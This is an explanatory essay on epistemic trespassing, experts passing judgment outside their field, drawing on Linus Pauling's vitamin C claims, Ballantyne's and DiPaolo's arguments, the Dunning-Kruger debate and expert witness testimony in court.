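# Epistemic trespassing and deference to experts outside their field

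## What it means for an expert to speak outside their field

Epistemic trespassing occurs when an expert in one field passes judgment in another field where they lack competence. The topic belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. It also draws on psychology, because much of it depends on how well skill transfers between subjects and whom people choose to trust. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) opens with the usual example, the American chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later told the public that large doses of vitamin C would ward off colds and help treat cancer.

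### Pauling and vitamin C

Many people consider Pauling the greatest chemist of the twentieth century. He grounded chemistry in quantum mechanics and discovered the basic structural features of proteins. He also showed that haemoglobin from patients with sickle cell anaemia carries a different electric charge from normal haemoglobin, which laid the groundwork for molecular medicine. He received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, the latter after campaigning against nuclear weapons tests. In 1970 he published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, a best-seller for lay readers.

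Linus Pauling had done no experiments on colds himself. Hemilä (2012) recounts in *Linus Pauling, vitamin C, and the common cold* that Pauling pooled four of other people's placebo-controlled trials and relied most on one, in which 279 children at a skiing school in the Swiss Alps took either a gram of vitamin C a day or a placebo. The vitamin group had 45% fewer colds, and their colds were 31% shorter. Pauling concluded that gram doses would prevent colds in the general population, but children on a skiing course are a poor sample of that population. He also did not consider that the children might have been getting too little vitamin C from their food, in which case a much smaller dose could have worked as well.

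Within a decade, about twenty new trials tested such high doses, largely because Pauling had made the question famous. Cochrane's *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (2013), a systematic review that Hemilä co-wrote, pools the results. Among 10,708 people in the general population, taking vitamin C regularly barely changed the risk of catching a cold (the risk ratio was 0.97, where 1 means no difference). Regular use shortened colds by 8% in adults and 14% in children. Among 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, it cut the risk by about half, which is consistent with the result from the Alps. Pauling was right that vitamin C has some effect, but wrong that it prevents colds in most people. Hemilä, who is generally sympathetic to him, calls him "greatly over-optimistic".

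The cancer claim was much bolder. In *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer*, Cameron and Pauling (1976) compared 100 terminal patients in Scotland who had received vitamin C with 1,000 patients whom a doctor had chosen from hospital records to match them. Most of the treated patients had received about 10 grams a day, first by infusion and then by mouth. The treated patients lived 204 days on average and the others 50. The patients had not been randomly assigned to the two groups, so something besides the vitamin may explain the gap. Cameron and Pauling nevertheless surmised that earlier treatment might extend a patient's life expectancy from, say, five years to twenty.

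Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic in the United States found that high-dose vitamin C did not help patients with advanced cancer. Creagan and colleagues (1979), in *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients*, gave patients 10 grams a day or a placebo. Among the 123 patients they could evaluate, the two groups' survival curves were nearly identical. Earlier chemotherapy might have interfered with the effect, so Moertel and colleagues (1985), in *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients*, tested 100 patients who had never had chemotherapy. They also found no benefit. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

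The Mayo doctors gave the vitamin only by mouth, whereas Cameron's patients began with infusions. *Intravenous Vitamin C for Cancer Therapy* (2018) traces much of the controversy to that difference, because the body handles the two routes very differently. Hoppe, Freuding and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of oral and intravenous vitamin C use*, reviewed 21 studies and found no apparent effect from oral doses and mixed results for intravenous ones. *A randomized trial of pharmacological ascorbate, gemcitabine, and nab-paclitaxel* (2024) reported that patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer survived 16 months when doctors added infusions of 75 grams, three times a week, to their chemotherapy, against 8.3 months on chemotherapy alone. That trial treated only 34 people, too few to settle much, and tested a far larger dose than Pauling's, but the question of whether infusions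 help is still open, unlike the question about tablets.

Many lay people believed Linus Pauling about vitamin C. American production of the vitamin rose from 8.9 million pounds in 1969 to 11.7 million in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration was alarmed and proposed requiring a prescription for the largest doses, but it gave up after members of Congress received more mail about the proposal than about anything except the Vietnam War. Doctors were skeptical, possibly too skeptical. Hemilä cites a 1990 Dutch survey in which 20% of general practitioners thought vitamin C worked against colds, while 47% thought homeopathy did.

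### Fields, experts and trespassers

Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions. A field can be as broad as biochemistry or as narrow as a handful of questions about one vitamin, and its borders are often blurry. An expert has, at a given time, enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. The definition doesn't require an academic post, a degree, or correct views. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of his views were mistaken, because he had the evidence and knew how to weigh it. A novice lacks that evidence and skill, and can reach a good answer only by trusting someone who has them. Expertise is relative to a field, so a Nobel laureate in one subject may be a novice in another.

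A trespasser can be correct without being competent. If vitamin C infusions do turn out to prolong the lives of cancer patients, that would not show that Pauling was competent to say so in 1976, and Ballantyne would attribute his being right to luck.

Some trespassing is hard to notice because the question belongs to more than one field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all help explain what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Questions can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mostly with analysis and thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists began running experiments on what happens in the brain before a conscious choice. A philosopher who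 carried on as before now lacked part of the evidence, and so, on this view, could be trespassing while still working on the same question.

Pauling's question also looks hybridized. He was qualified to speak on the chemistry of vitamin C, but whether taking it prevents colds also depends on nutrition and on how to read a clinical trial. According to the US National Library of Medicine, he worked from 1973 until his death in 1994 on what he called "orthomolecular medicine", the idea that good health comes from having the right molecules in the body in the right amounts. By Ballantyne's definition, he became an expert in the subject only if he acquired the necessary evidence and skill, though two decades of work would be enough for most people to do so.

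People accused of trespassing often deny it. When reviewers complained that the philosopher Colin McGinn had ignored the experimental research on disgust in his book about it, McGinn replied that the book's main question belonged to philosophy alone. Whether he was right depends on what evidence the question needs, and the two sides disagree about that.

In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning use "trespassing" more broadly, for anyone who overrides the experts, including people with no expertise. The narrower sense, which requires real expertise in some field, picks out the more puzzling cases, because someone like Pauling is harder to ignore than a crank with no achievements.

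Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question in someone else's field, which he thinks can be perfectly proper, from holding a confident answer to it. Pauling could have investigated, and arguably done good science, by pooling the four trials, noticing a striking result among skiing children and asking for a larger study of ordinary adults. But he told the public to expect fewer colds, which was a confident answer. The philosopher Alfred Mele took another approach when scientists announced that free will was an illusion. He learned enough of their science to judge what it meant for the philosophical debate.

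A trespasser also differs from a pseudo-expert, though one person can be both. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) defines a pseudo-expert as someone who seeks public recognition as an expert in some field, acts the part by advising non-experts, and is unable or unwilling to do that job properly, when real experts exist who would do it better. Its opening case is Stéphane Bourgoin, who appeared on French television for decades as an authority on serial killers and had invented both FBI training and a murdered wife. Bourgoin was not a trespasser, because he had no expertise in a neighbouring field. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, by contrast, was judging a subject outside his field when he called philosophy useless. But he did not ask anyone to regard him as a philosopher, so Fuhrer and colleagues do not count him as a pseudo-expert.

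The same test sets other familiar types apart. A pundit comments on everything and usually claims only to be well informed. A con artist wants money and needs to fool only the person who is about to pay. A scientist who fabricates data is a fraud, but may never leave their own field or address the public. Fuhrer and colleagues list Pauling among the trespassers. Arguably, the later Pauling also came close to meeting their conditions for a pseudo-expert, since he ran an institute under his own name and recommended a treatment to patients everywhere. But no one has shown that he claimed credentials he lacked, and his real ones were so impressive that he had no need to.

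### An old worry

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates describes testing people in Athens who had a reputation for wisdom, first politicians, then poets, and finally craftsmen. He found that the craftsmen did know their crafts, but that this success led each of them to think himself "very wise in most important pursuits", an error that "overshadowed the wisdom they had" (in the translation that Ballantyne quotes).

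The economist Friedrich Hayek (1974), in his *Banquet speech*, was more concerned with how experts who speak outside their field affect everyone else. He had just received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, and said he would have advised against creating it because it gives one person an authority that nobody in economics ought to have. He thought this did no harm in the natural sciences, where a laureate mainly influences fellow experts, who "will soon cut him down to size if he exceeds his competence". But an economist mainly influences politicians, journalists, civil servants and the general public. Hayek said the press treats laureates in economics as competent on every problem of society, and they may come to believe it themselves. He was half inclined to make them swear an oath of humility, never to exceed the limits of their competence in public.

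Pauling's story casts some doubt on Hayek's confidence in the natural sciences. Experts did challenge Pauling quickly, with three influential papers against vitamin C for colds in 1975, only months after the speech. But he had a large audience outside the profession, like Hayek's economist, and *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA* (2025) still lists the claim that vitamin C prevents or cures colds as a common myth.

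### The speaker's question and the listener's question

When experts speak outside their field, they have to ask whether they may judge the matter, and their listeners have to ask whether to believe them. In a paper mostly about speakers, Ballantyne argues that they will usually have reason to be less confident. Hayek's speech is mostly about listeners.

Whether an expert is entitled to a view outside their field is a separate question from whether others have good reason to accept it. A chemist who has mastered medical statistics may be entitled to a view on a drug trial, but a stranger who sees only a chemistry degree has little reason to accept it. Conversely, someone who read Pauling's book on vitamin C in 1971 was not obviously foolish to buy the tablets, even if Pauling was wrong to be so sure. He had two Nobel Prizes and cited controlled trials, and the book had just won the Phi Beta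 Kappa award for the best scientific book of the year.

The listener faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how someone without expertise can tell which apparent expert to trust. Plato saw the difficulty in the *Charmides*, where only a real doctor can unmask a fake one. If that is right, people would have to become experts to recognise one, which defeats the purpose of having experts. Philosophers have since proposed cues that a novice could use, such as a past record of success. But when experts trespass, these cues may be genuine evidence of expertise in a different field. Pauling's prizes, for example, were evidence of expertise in chemistry.

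The problem is harder in some fields than in others. Fuhrer and colleagues note that Aristotle was less pessimistic than Plato, since someone who cannot make a shoe can still put it on and feel whether it fits. Shoemaking is a checkable field, meaning that outsiders can see whether the expert got it right. Political forecasting is mostly uncheckable, and Fuhrer and colleagues give the example of a prediction that Europe's debt crisis "may be very close to going critical". Because "may" gives no probability and "critical" is undefined, the forecaster can claim to have been right whatever happens. Many fields fall in between. For example, colds go away by themselves, so a person who takes vitamin C and recovers has learned almost nothing about whether it works. It took trials with thousands of people to detect an 8% difference in how long a cold lasts.

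Artificial intelligence makes the listener's question more pressing. AI's best-proven successes are in mathematics and coding, where people can check the answers. Anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Fuhrer and colleagues observe that theorems are precise but arcane to lay people, but software can check a formal proof line by line, so even someone who could never follow the argument can learn whether it is valid. People also ask the same systems how to bring up a difficult teenager, whether a war is just, or what the economy will look like in twenty years, and they have no comparable way to check those answers. Someone who has watched an AI system fix a bug has good evidence about its programming ability, but it is far less clear how much they have learned about the quality of its parenting advice.

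## The argument that experts should hold back outside their field

Ballantyne argues against experts who know that a question draws on another field and answer it confidently anyway. He thinks they nearly always have a reason to be less sure, and that they should usually give up the confident answer until they have learned more or found help. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote in the preface to his 1944 book on biology that people expect a scientist to keep to topics he has mastered, as a matter of noblesse oblige, the duty of the privileged to treat others well. Ballantyne replies that trespassers also do themselves a disservice, because they end up with confident beliefs that they have no good grounds for, and this matters more to his argument than good manners.

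### From missing knowledge to doubt

An expert in one field may lack another field's evidence, its skills, or both. A statistician who can assess drug trials but has not read the relevant ones lacks only the evidence. A historian who has read every trial report but cannot tell a good trial from a bad one lacks only the skills. An astrophysicist who has never studied philosophy probably lacks both.

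Suppose a metaphysician, a philosopher who studies the basic nature of reality, concludes that nobody has free will. She knows that neuroscientists and psychologists have findings that bear on the question, and that she is a novice in their fields. Ballantyne thinks she should reason roughly as follows. She has reached her judgment without some of the relevant evidence or skill. That is not a reliable or responsible way to answer the question, which requires expertise in both fields. So she seems to have broken an epistemic norm (a standard for forming beliefs well), and she has a reason to lower her confidence.

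His general principle covers experts who accept an answer to a question but recognise that they lack another field's evidence on that question, or the skills to evaluate that evidence. They have a reason to be less confident in their answer, unless they have reason to accept a defence, which is a reason to think that they broke no norm after all. So the burden of proof falls on the trespasser.

The metaphysician's reason for doubt is that she has never looked at a recording of someone's brain just before they make a choice. Such a recording might be evidence about free will. Her not having seen one makes no difference to whether people are free, but it is evidence about how she reached her view, and so about how firmly she can reasonably hold it. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. Similarly, a doctor who calculates a dose and then remembers that she has been awake for thirty hours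 has a good reason to check her arithmetic, even though she has learned nothing about the right dose.

Ignoring relevant evidence is often harmless, though. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows two fairly reliable tests for the same engine problem, one that takes five minutes and another that takes several hours. If the quick test finds no problem, the mechanic can sensibly stop there without knowing what the long test would show, because he has good reason to think the quick test is enough. Ballantyne says the trespasser has no such reason. She knows her question is hybridized, so she has grounds to doubt that her own field's resources are enough to answer it.

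This step is less secure than it looks, because Ballantyne describes hybridized questions in two ways. Sometimes he means that a reliable answer requires evidence or skills from both fields, so the metaphysician's own resources fall short by definition. But he also describes them as questions that experts in different fields "could try to answer using their own resources". The engine question would fit that description too if its two tests belonged to different trades, but each test could still be adequate by itself. So the metaphysician needs a reason to believe that her question requires neuroscience, beyond the fact that neuroscientists are working on it. Colin McGinn defended his book on disgust essentially by denying that his question required the experimental research.

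### Three defences

The metaphysician might reply that nothing in neuroscience could count against her view that nobody has free will. If scientists have found unconscious brain activity that precedes a choice, she might say, that can only support her view. If she is right, her ignorance of neuroscience doesn't weaken her position. Ballantyne accepts that this kind of defence sometimes works, and he uses it himself against astrology. Astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he has good reason to think their methods are unreliable, so he can dismiss their claims without learning those methods.

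It is much harder to know this about a serious field. The evidence in a live debate is usually mixed, and a philosopher who has heard only about the experiments that support her view can't tell what the others found. She could learn the science, but then she would no longer be trespassing. She could also ask the scientists, which might show her how little she knew about their work. People tend to dismiss research they don't do. Ballantyne says many philosophers from other specialties have told him that the Gettier problem, a famous puzzle in his own specialty about what knowledge is, was "a complete waste of time".

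The metaphysician might say instead that her own arguments settle the matter, whatever the scientists find. Ballantyne replies that she then has to explain why everyone is still arguing. She may have a new proof that nobody has read, but more likely other people know the argument and remain unconvinced, which should make her wonder whether it is as good as she thinks. This is a reasonable test for academic debates, but it works less well where someone profits from prolonging a debate, because the dispute could then go on for years after the evidence had settled it. Ballantyne himself reports that manufacturers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's campaign against conventional medicine.

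Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that the expert's skills carry over. Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist who writes against religion, has suggested that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists like him lack. The metaphysician might say that she has spent twenty years finding flaws in arguments, and that a neuroscience paper is just another argument.

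Even if her skills carry over, she still lacks the evidence, so this defence is incomplete. She also needs a reason to believe that they carry over, and experiments on learning suggest that people often fail to transfer skills to unfamiliar settings. Ballantyne thinks a track record in the new field would help, but a trespasser usually has none. If a classically trained pianist says he can play bebop like Oscar Peterson without having studied jazz, the sensible response is to ask him to play. General habits of good thinking don't solve the problem either, because people need background knowledge to use them. Considering other explanations is good practice in any field, but someone who doesn't know what else could produce a particular brain signal won't think of them.

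Ballantyne allows an exception when the expert knows that the two fields have the same underlying structure. A statistician who moves from crop trials to drug trials has a much better case than a metaphysician who moves from thought experiments to brain scans. How often experts can rightly claim this exception is partly an empirical question. The answer matters because an expert whose skills carry over may need only to read up on the evidence.

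### Learning, narrowing and asking a colleague

An expert without a defence can still address the gap, most thoroughly by gaining expertise in the second field, as Alfred Mele did with the science of free will. Some fields now include this in their training. Doctoral students in the philosophy of physics, for example, take graduate courses in physics. But nobody can do this for every question that interests them.

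Experts can also confine themselves to a narrower question. The metaphysician could stop judging whether people are free and judge only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Even this question, which looks purely philosophical, may need more than one kind of expertise, because it raises questions in the philosophy of science about what laws of nature are, and the debate relies on intuitions that experimental philosophers now study. A conditional claim is safer, such as "if the neuroscientists are right about how the brain makes choices, then nobody is free". Ballantyne counts this as staying within one's own field, because the philosopher vouches only for the step from the science to the conclusion.

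His third remedy is to work with someone from the other field. He calls this an "easement", after the legal right to cross another person's land. If a neuroscientist tests the metaphysician's answer and thinks it sounds right, it becomes more reasonable for her to hold, even though she still doesn't know the neuroscience. This is the most practical of his suggestions, but it brings back the novice/expert problem. The metaphysician has to judge whether her colleague's views are typical of the field, and what to do if other, equally qualified neuroscientists disagree. Ballantyne raises both difficulties but doesn't resolve them.

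### Why trespassers may not notice

These remedies help only experts who realise they have left their field, and Pauling apparently did not. Ballantyne explains this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, which he calls "a well-confirmed idea from psychology". In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave undergraduates tests in subjects such as logic and grammar, and asked them how well they had done. On a logic test, the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a correct answer as to produce one, so someone with poor grammar cannot see their own mistakes.

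Other researchers have found the same pattern many times, but they have long disputed its cause. Part of the cause is regression to the mean. Some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck on the day, so a fair estimate of their own ability will look too high compared with that day's score. A bigger problem is that most people estimate their scores badly and tend to guess somewhat above the middle. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, cite an earlier study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their own knowledge at around 7 out of 10. Subtracting the scores from the ratings makes the least knowledgeable people seem the most deluded, even though everyone made roughly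 the same guess.

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replies that the pattern persists when researchers guard against such artefacts. In one study, researchers grouped economics students by their earlier grades instead of by their results on the exam they were predicting, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. He also cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 of whom failed the test. Only three of those 36 realised they had failed before they saw a video of themselves.

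Dunning also relies on *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), which repeated two of the original studies online with about 3,500 people in each. It compared two mathematical models in which people estimate their scores by starting with a belief about their ability and adjusting it according to how well they think they answered each question. In the simpler model, everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer was right, while in the other that chance depends on the person's score. The second model fitted the data better, as Kruger and Dunning would predict, but the difference between people was modest. In the grammar study, the estimated chance of misjudging an answer fell from 45% for someone who got everything wrong to 35% for someone with a perfect score. *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger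 effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) points out that when Jansen and colleagues grouped people into quarters, as the original studies did, the two models' predictions were practically indistinguishable.

A more direct approach is to ask people how sure they are of each answer. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022), 151 students and graduates solved 90 puzzles about patterns of shapes and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Weak performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would expect, but they were also less confident overall. The weakest had an average confidence of about 2.3, about the same as the best performers had on the puzzles they got wrong. The 2026 study of Covid-19 tested 537 British adults on biology and probability, and people who knew less were again less confident in their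 answers.

The evidence is mixed. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference poster by Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), reports that among 383 undergraduates who took a 20-question English test, low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes research on 1,985 American students who knew little about politics and readily admitted it when asked to rate their knowledge in general. The researchers suspect that people overrate themselves more when they estimate how they did on a particular test than when they give a general rating.

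The Dunning-Kruger pattern is real, but the evidence that ignorance itself makes people overconfident is weak. Neil Levy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Dunning-Kruger Discussion* (2022), advised fellow philosophers not to rely on the effect for now. Ballantyne can keep part of his explanation, since people who know little about a subject do seem worse at spotting their own mistakes in it. That could explain why Pauling did not notice a particular error, but not why he was so sure of himself. The people in these experiments also were not distinguished experts in another field, as trespassers are.

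Dunning's critics McIntosh and Della Sala agree with him that using the wrong rule can produce genuine overconfidence. Dunning describes a study that asked people financial questions, such as how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year and say £200. They are quite confident because they have a rule and have applied it correctly. People with no rule in mind are more aware that they don't know the answer. Experts who enter a new field bring many rules that worked in their old one, so misapplied rules may explain confident trespassing better than ignorance alone, although the study did not test experts.

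### Claiming to know what does not exist

Believing oneself knowledgeable can also lead to overclaiming, which is claiming knowledge of things that don't exist. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

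These people might have just been trying to look good. So in another experiment the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were made up. People who thought of themselves as knowledgeable were still more likely to claim familiarity with made-up terms such as "meta-toxins". To test whether thinking of yourself as knowledgeable causes such claims, the researchers randomly assigned people to an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz then thought they knew more about American geography, and were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

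Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, attributes the result to a "feeling of knowing". Someone who knows some biology has seen words like "metabolic", so "meta-toxin" sounds familiar, and if they expect to know biology, they mistake that familiarity for knowledge. His headline overstates the finding, because the five studies, with 570 participants in all, measured how much people thought they knew and did not recruit professional experts.

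The studies also give no direct evidence that confidence spreads from one field to another. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology, and the link was specific to each subject. Still, people decide for themselves how wide their subject is. A chemist who thinks of nutrition as a branch of chemistry may feel confident in it for that reason, as Pauling may have with his orthomolecular medicine. If so, trespassers might overclaim because they don't think they have left their field.

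### How much confidence to give up

Ballantyne does not say how far a trespasser's confidence should fall. His principle gives only a reason to lower it, and someone who went from 95% to 94% would have lowered it. Yet he often draws the much stronger conclusion that trespassers should give up the confident answer altogether.

Probability theory can fill some of the gap. A person's confidence now should equal the average of the levels she thinks she might reach after seeing the missing evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise she expects the evidence to shift her confidence in a particular direction but has not adjusted for it. Suppose the metaphysician is 95% sure that nobody has free will, but thinks there is a 30% chance that learning the neuroscience would lower her confidence to 50%. Even if it would make her completely certain in every other case, the average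 is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85, so she cannot consistently be more than 85% sure now. If the chance of dropping to 50% were only 10%, the maximum would be 95%, just high enough for her to keep her current confidence.

On this reckoning, how far her confidence should fall depends on how likely the other field's evidence is to change her mind, and by how much. The mechanic can ignore the long test because it would rarely overturn the quick one. A philosopher who was only 60% sure might not need to change her confidence at all, since the evidence she hasn't seen could just as easily raise it as lower it. This supports Ballantyne's advice where experts are nearly certain, but it doesn't show that they should have no opinion. A novice will also struggle to tell whether the chance of a setback is 10% or 30%, which is a good reason to ask someone who knows the field.

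Ballantyne's argument allows interdisciplinary research, because he objects only to confident answers. He thinks trespassing is widespread, guesses that deans and grant agencies encourage it by funding such research, and suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions. For example, hardly anyone has mastered every field that bears on the Cretaceous extinction, so on a strict reading hardly anyone could be confident about what killed the dinosaurs. But members of a team can rely on each other, so a geologist need not master palaeontology if she has good reason to trust the palaeontologist. The argument therefore counts most strongly against a lone author who borrows from another field's literature.

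Ballantyne's own paper is an example, since he is a philosopher who relies on psychology both to doubt that skills carry over and to explain why trespassers don't notice their mistakes. He called the Dunning-Kruger effect well confirmed, although critics had published the statistical objection in 2002. He was editing a book with Dunning at the time, so he had the kind of colleague he recommends, but Dunning was on one side of the dispute. A philosopher who had asked McIntosh would have heard a very different view. Ballantyne's prediction that many trespassers will be oblivious to their lack of good judgment depends largely on who is right about the effect, though his principle about missing evidence does not.

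## The argument that trespassing abuses the listener's trust

Ballantyne's argument concerns what experts can reasonably believe, so it applies equally to a chemist who keeps an overconfident theory about vitamins to himself and to one who publishes it in a best-seller. DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that the wrong lies in what trespassers do to other people. He calls trespassing "an abuse of expert authority that neglects novice vulnerabilities".

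### What the account has to explain

DiPaolo sets four requirements for a good account of what is wrong with trespassing, three of them based on limits he finds in Ballantyne's account. One requirement is that the account explain what is wrong in the cases that made people interested in trespassing, such as Pauling's. Many people are overconfident about vitamins, but Pauling's certainty led many others to buy them. Ballantyne's principle covers Pauling's overconfidence but not its effect on the people who bought vitamins.

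The account should also cover trespassers who don't acknowledge that they are trespassing. Ballantyne's principle gives a reason for doubt only to experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills. It doesn't apply to experts who never notice this lack, so the most oblivious trespassers receive the least criticism.

Expertise must also be part of the explanation of what is wrong with trespassing. A bus driver who is certain that nobody has free will, and knows she has read no neuroscience, has much the same reason for doubt as Ballantyne's metaphysician. If missing evidence were the whole problem, trespassing would be no different from a layperson's overconfidence.

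DiPaolo argues separately for his fourth requirement, which is that the account should explain why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others.

His own answer starts with the novice, who can't assess an expert's reasons and so has to rely on having correctly identified the speaker as an expert. When the speaker is trespassing, the listener has found a real expert, but in a different field. A careful listener can therefore do almost everything right and still get bad advice. The speaker is usually better placed to know where their expertise stops, so it is reasonable to expect them to check. The account can therefore also apply to trespassers who don't realise they are trespassing. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong tablets because she didn't read the label means no harm, but she has neglected someone who was relying on her.

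*Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* gives a related reason to treat this as a moral matter. Some philosophers of science hold that scientists owe it to their colleagues to be careful about what they tell them, partly out of respect for them as people capable of knowledge. The paper extends this idea to the public, whose dependence on experts gives the relationship a moral side. The public arguably has a stronger claim to such care, since colleagues can often check what they are told.

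Frederick Seitz's career shows how such an abuse can work. Seitz was an accomplished solid-state physicist and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, but not an expert on the climate. He later advised a tobacco company and became a prominent sceptic about global warming. In 1998 he wrote to thousands of American scientists asking them to sign a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty, and he signed the letter as a past president of the Academy. The Academy publicly denied any connection with the petition.

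A more recent example is Scott Atlas, a neuroradiologist (a doctor who specialises in scans of the brain and spine) who advised President Trump on Covid-19 in 2020. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article on breast cancer screening, also cites Atlas as a trespasser and calls his case "particularly embarrassing to radiologists". Someone deciding whether to wear a mask that autumn could not easily check Atlas's reading of the evidence and might well have assumed that the White House had picked a specialist in epidemics.

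It is not always obvious who is trespassing in a case like this. Specialists in infection can judge whether masks stop a virus, but the decision to close schools also depends on economics and education. Neil Levy points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve typically can't say whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. By that standard, a virologist who went on television to demand a lockdown may have been trespassing too.

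An engineer who talks about politics at a family dinner doesn't abuse her relatives' trust in this way, however wrong she is. They know that she builds bridges and that this doesn't make her an expert on politics. They have political opinions of their own and can argue back. She may be overconfident, which is Ballantyne's complaint, but nobody is relying on her engineering degree. It would be different if her uncle asked her, as the scientist in the family, whether he could stop taking his blood pressure tablets. He would then be relying on an authority she doesn't have, and she ought to send him to his doctor.

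### Gerken's guideline

In 2018, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken treated trespassing as a problem for science communication. He uses the term "expert trespassing testimony" for what an expert in one field tells others about a different field. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, discusses two cases that Gerken imagined. In one, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming. She specializes in the composition of the atmosphere, but the interviewer asks how warming will affect marine life, and she answers.

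The station introduced the meteorologist as an expert on global warming, and few viewers will know that atmospheric chemistry and marine biology are separate specialties. They will probably give her answer about fish the same weight as her answer about carbon dioxide. She hasn't lied, and her answer may even be correct, but Gerken thinks it is morally problematic for a speaker to put people in circumstances that make it harder for them to form true beliefs, if the speaker could easily have avoided it. The meteorologist could have said "This is outside my expertise, but I think...".

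Gerken's guideline generalises this advice. If an audience is likely to take trespassing testimony for expert testimony, or could reasonably do so, the speaker should say that it isn't expert testimony. He regards this as a prima facie obligation, meaning one that stronger considerations can outweigh. The obligation applies even if the likely mistake would be unreasonable. For example, some admirers of a Nobel laureate will predictably believe anything the laureate says, and the laureate can't escape the obligation by saying that they should have known better. The engineer at dinner has no such obligation, because her relatives won't mistake her for a political scientist and couldn't reasonably do so.

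Satta notes that the guideline could mean either that a disclaimer removes the wrong, as an owner's permission does when someone walks across private land, or only that it makes the wrong less bad. Satta compares the second reading to advising a hit-and-run driver to call an ambulance while driving away. The driver should call, but leaving is still wrong. The difference between the readings matters most in court, where epistemic trespassing can send someone to prison.

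### Expert witnesses

In American federal courts, lay witnesses report what they perceived, such as a man running from a shop. Expert witnesses may also give opinions, under conditions set by Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A person can qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", but that knowledge must help the judge or jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact. The testimony must also rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has said explicitly that the side calling the witness must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

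Qualification under Rule 702 therefore depends on the question before the court. A knee surgeon's expertise may help a jury decide whether another surgeon botched a knee operation, but not how a virus spreads. According to the official notes to the rule's 2000 amendment, experts must base their testimony on knowledge or experience that their own field accepts, and must show how it supports their conclusion. In 1999 the Supreme Court also held that a witness must be as intellectually rigorous in court as an expert in the relevant field would be at work.

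Satta's main example is a Texas trial. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a prisoner with HIV, tried to escape during a transfer and spat twice in a guard's face, saying he was going to take somebody with him. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, which under Texas law required an act that could have killed the guard. Saliva does not transmit HIV. The court nevertheless admitted four witnesses as "experts on HIV", three of them for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Weeks.

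One prosecution witness, Paul Cameron, was a psychologist with no medical training who said he spent much of his time reading research. He testified that most experts accepted about ten cases of HIV transmission through saliva. Another, Lorraine Day, an orthopaedic surgeon who had started researching AIDS on her own, also said there were documented cases. The third, Mark Dowell, an infectious diseases physician, put the possibility of transmission at "low but certainly not zero". The defence called Richard Pollard, who ran a research programme on HIV infection. He said that nobody had ever shown transmission through saliva and that the virus in saliva is inactive. The appeals court upheld the conviction because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said saliva could transmit HIV.

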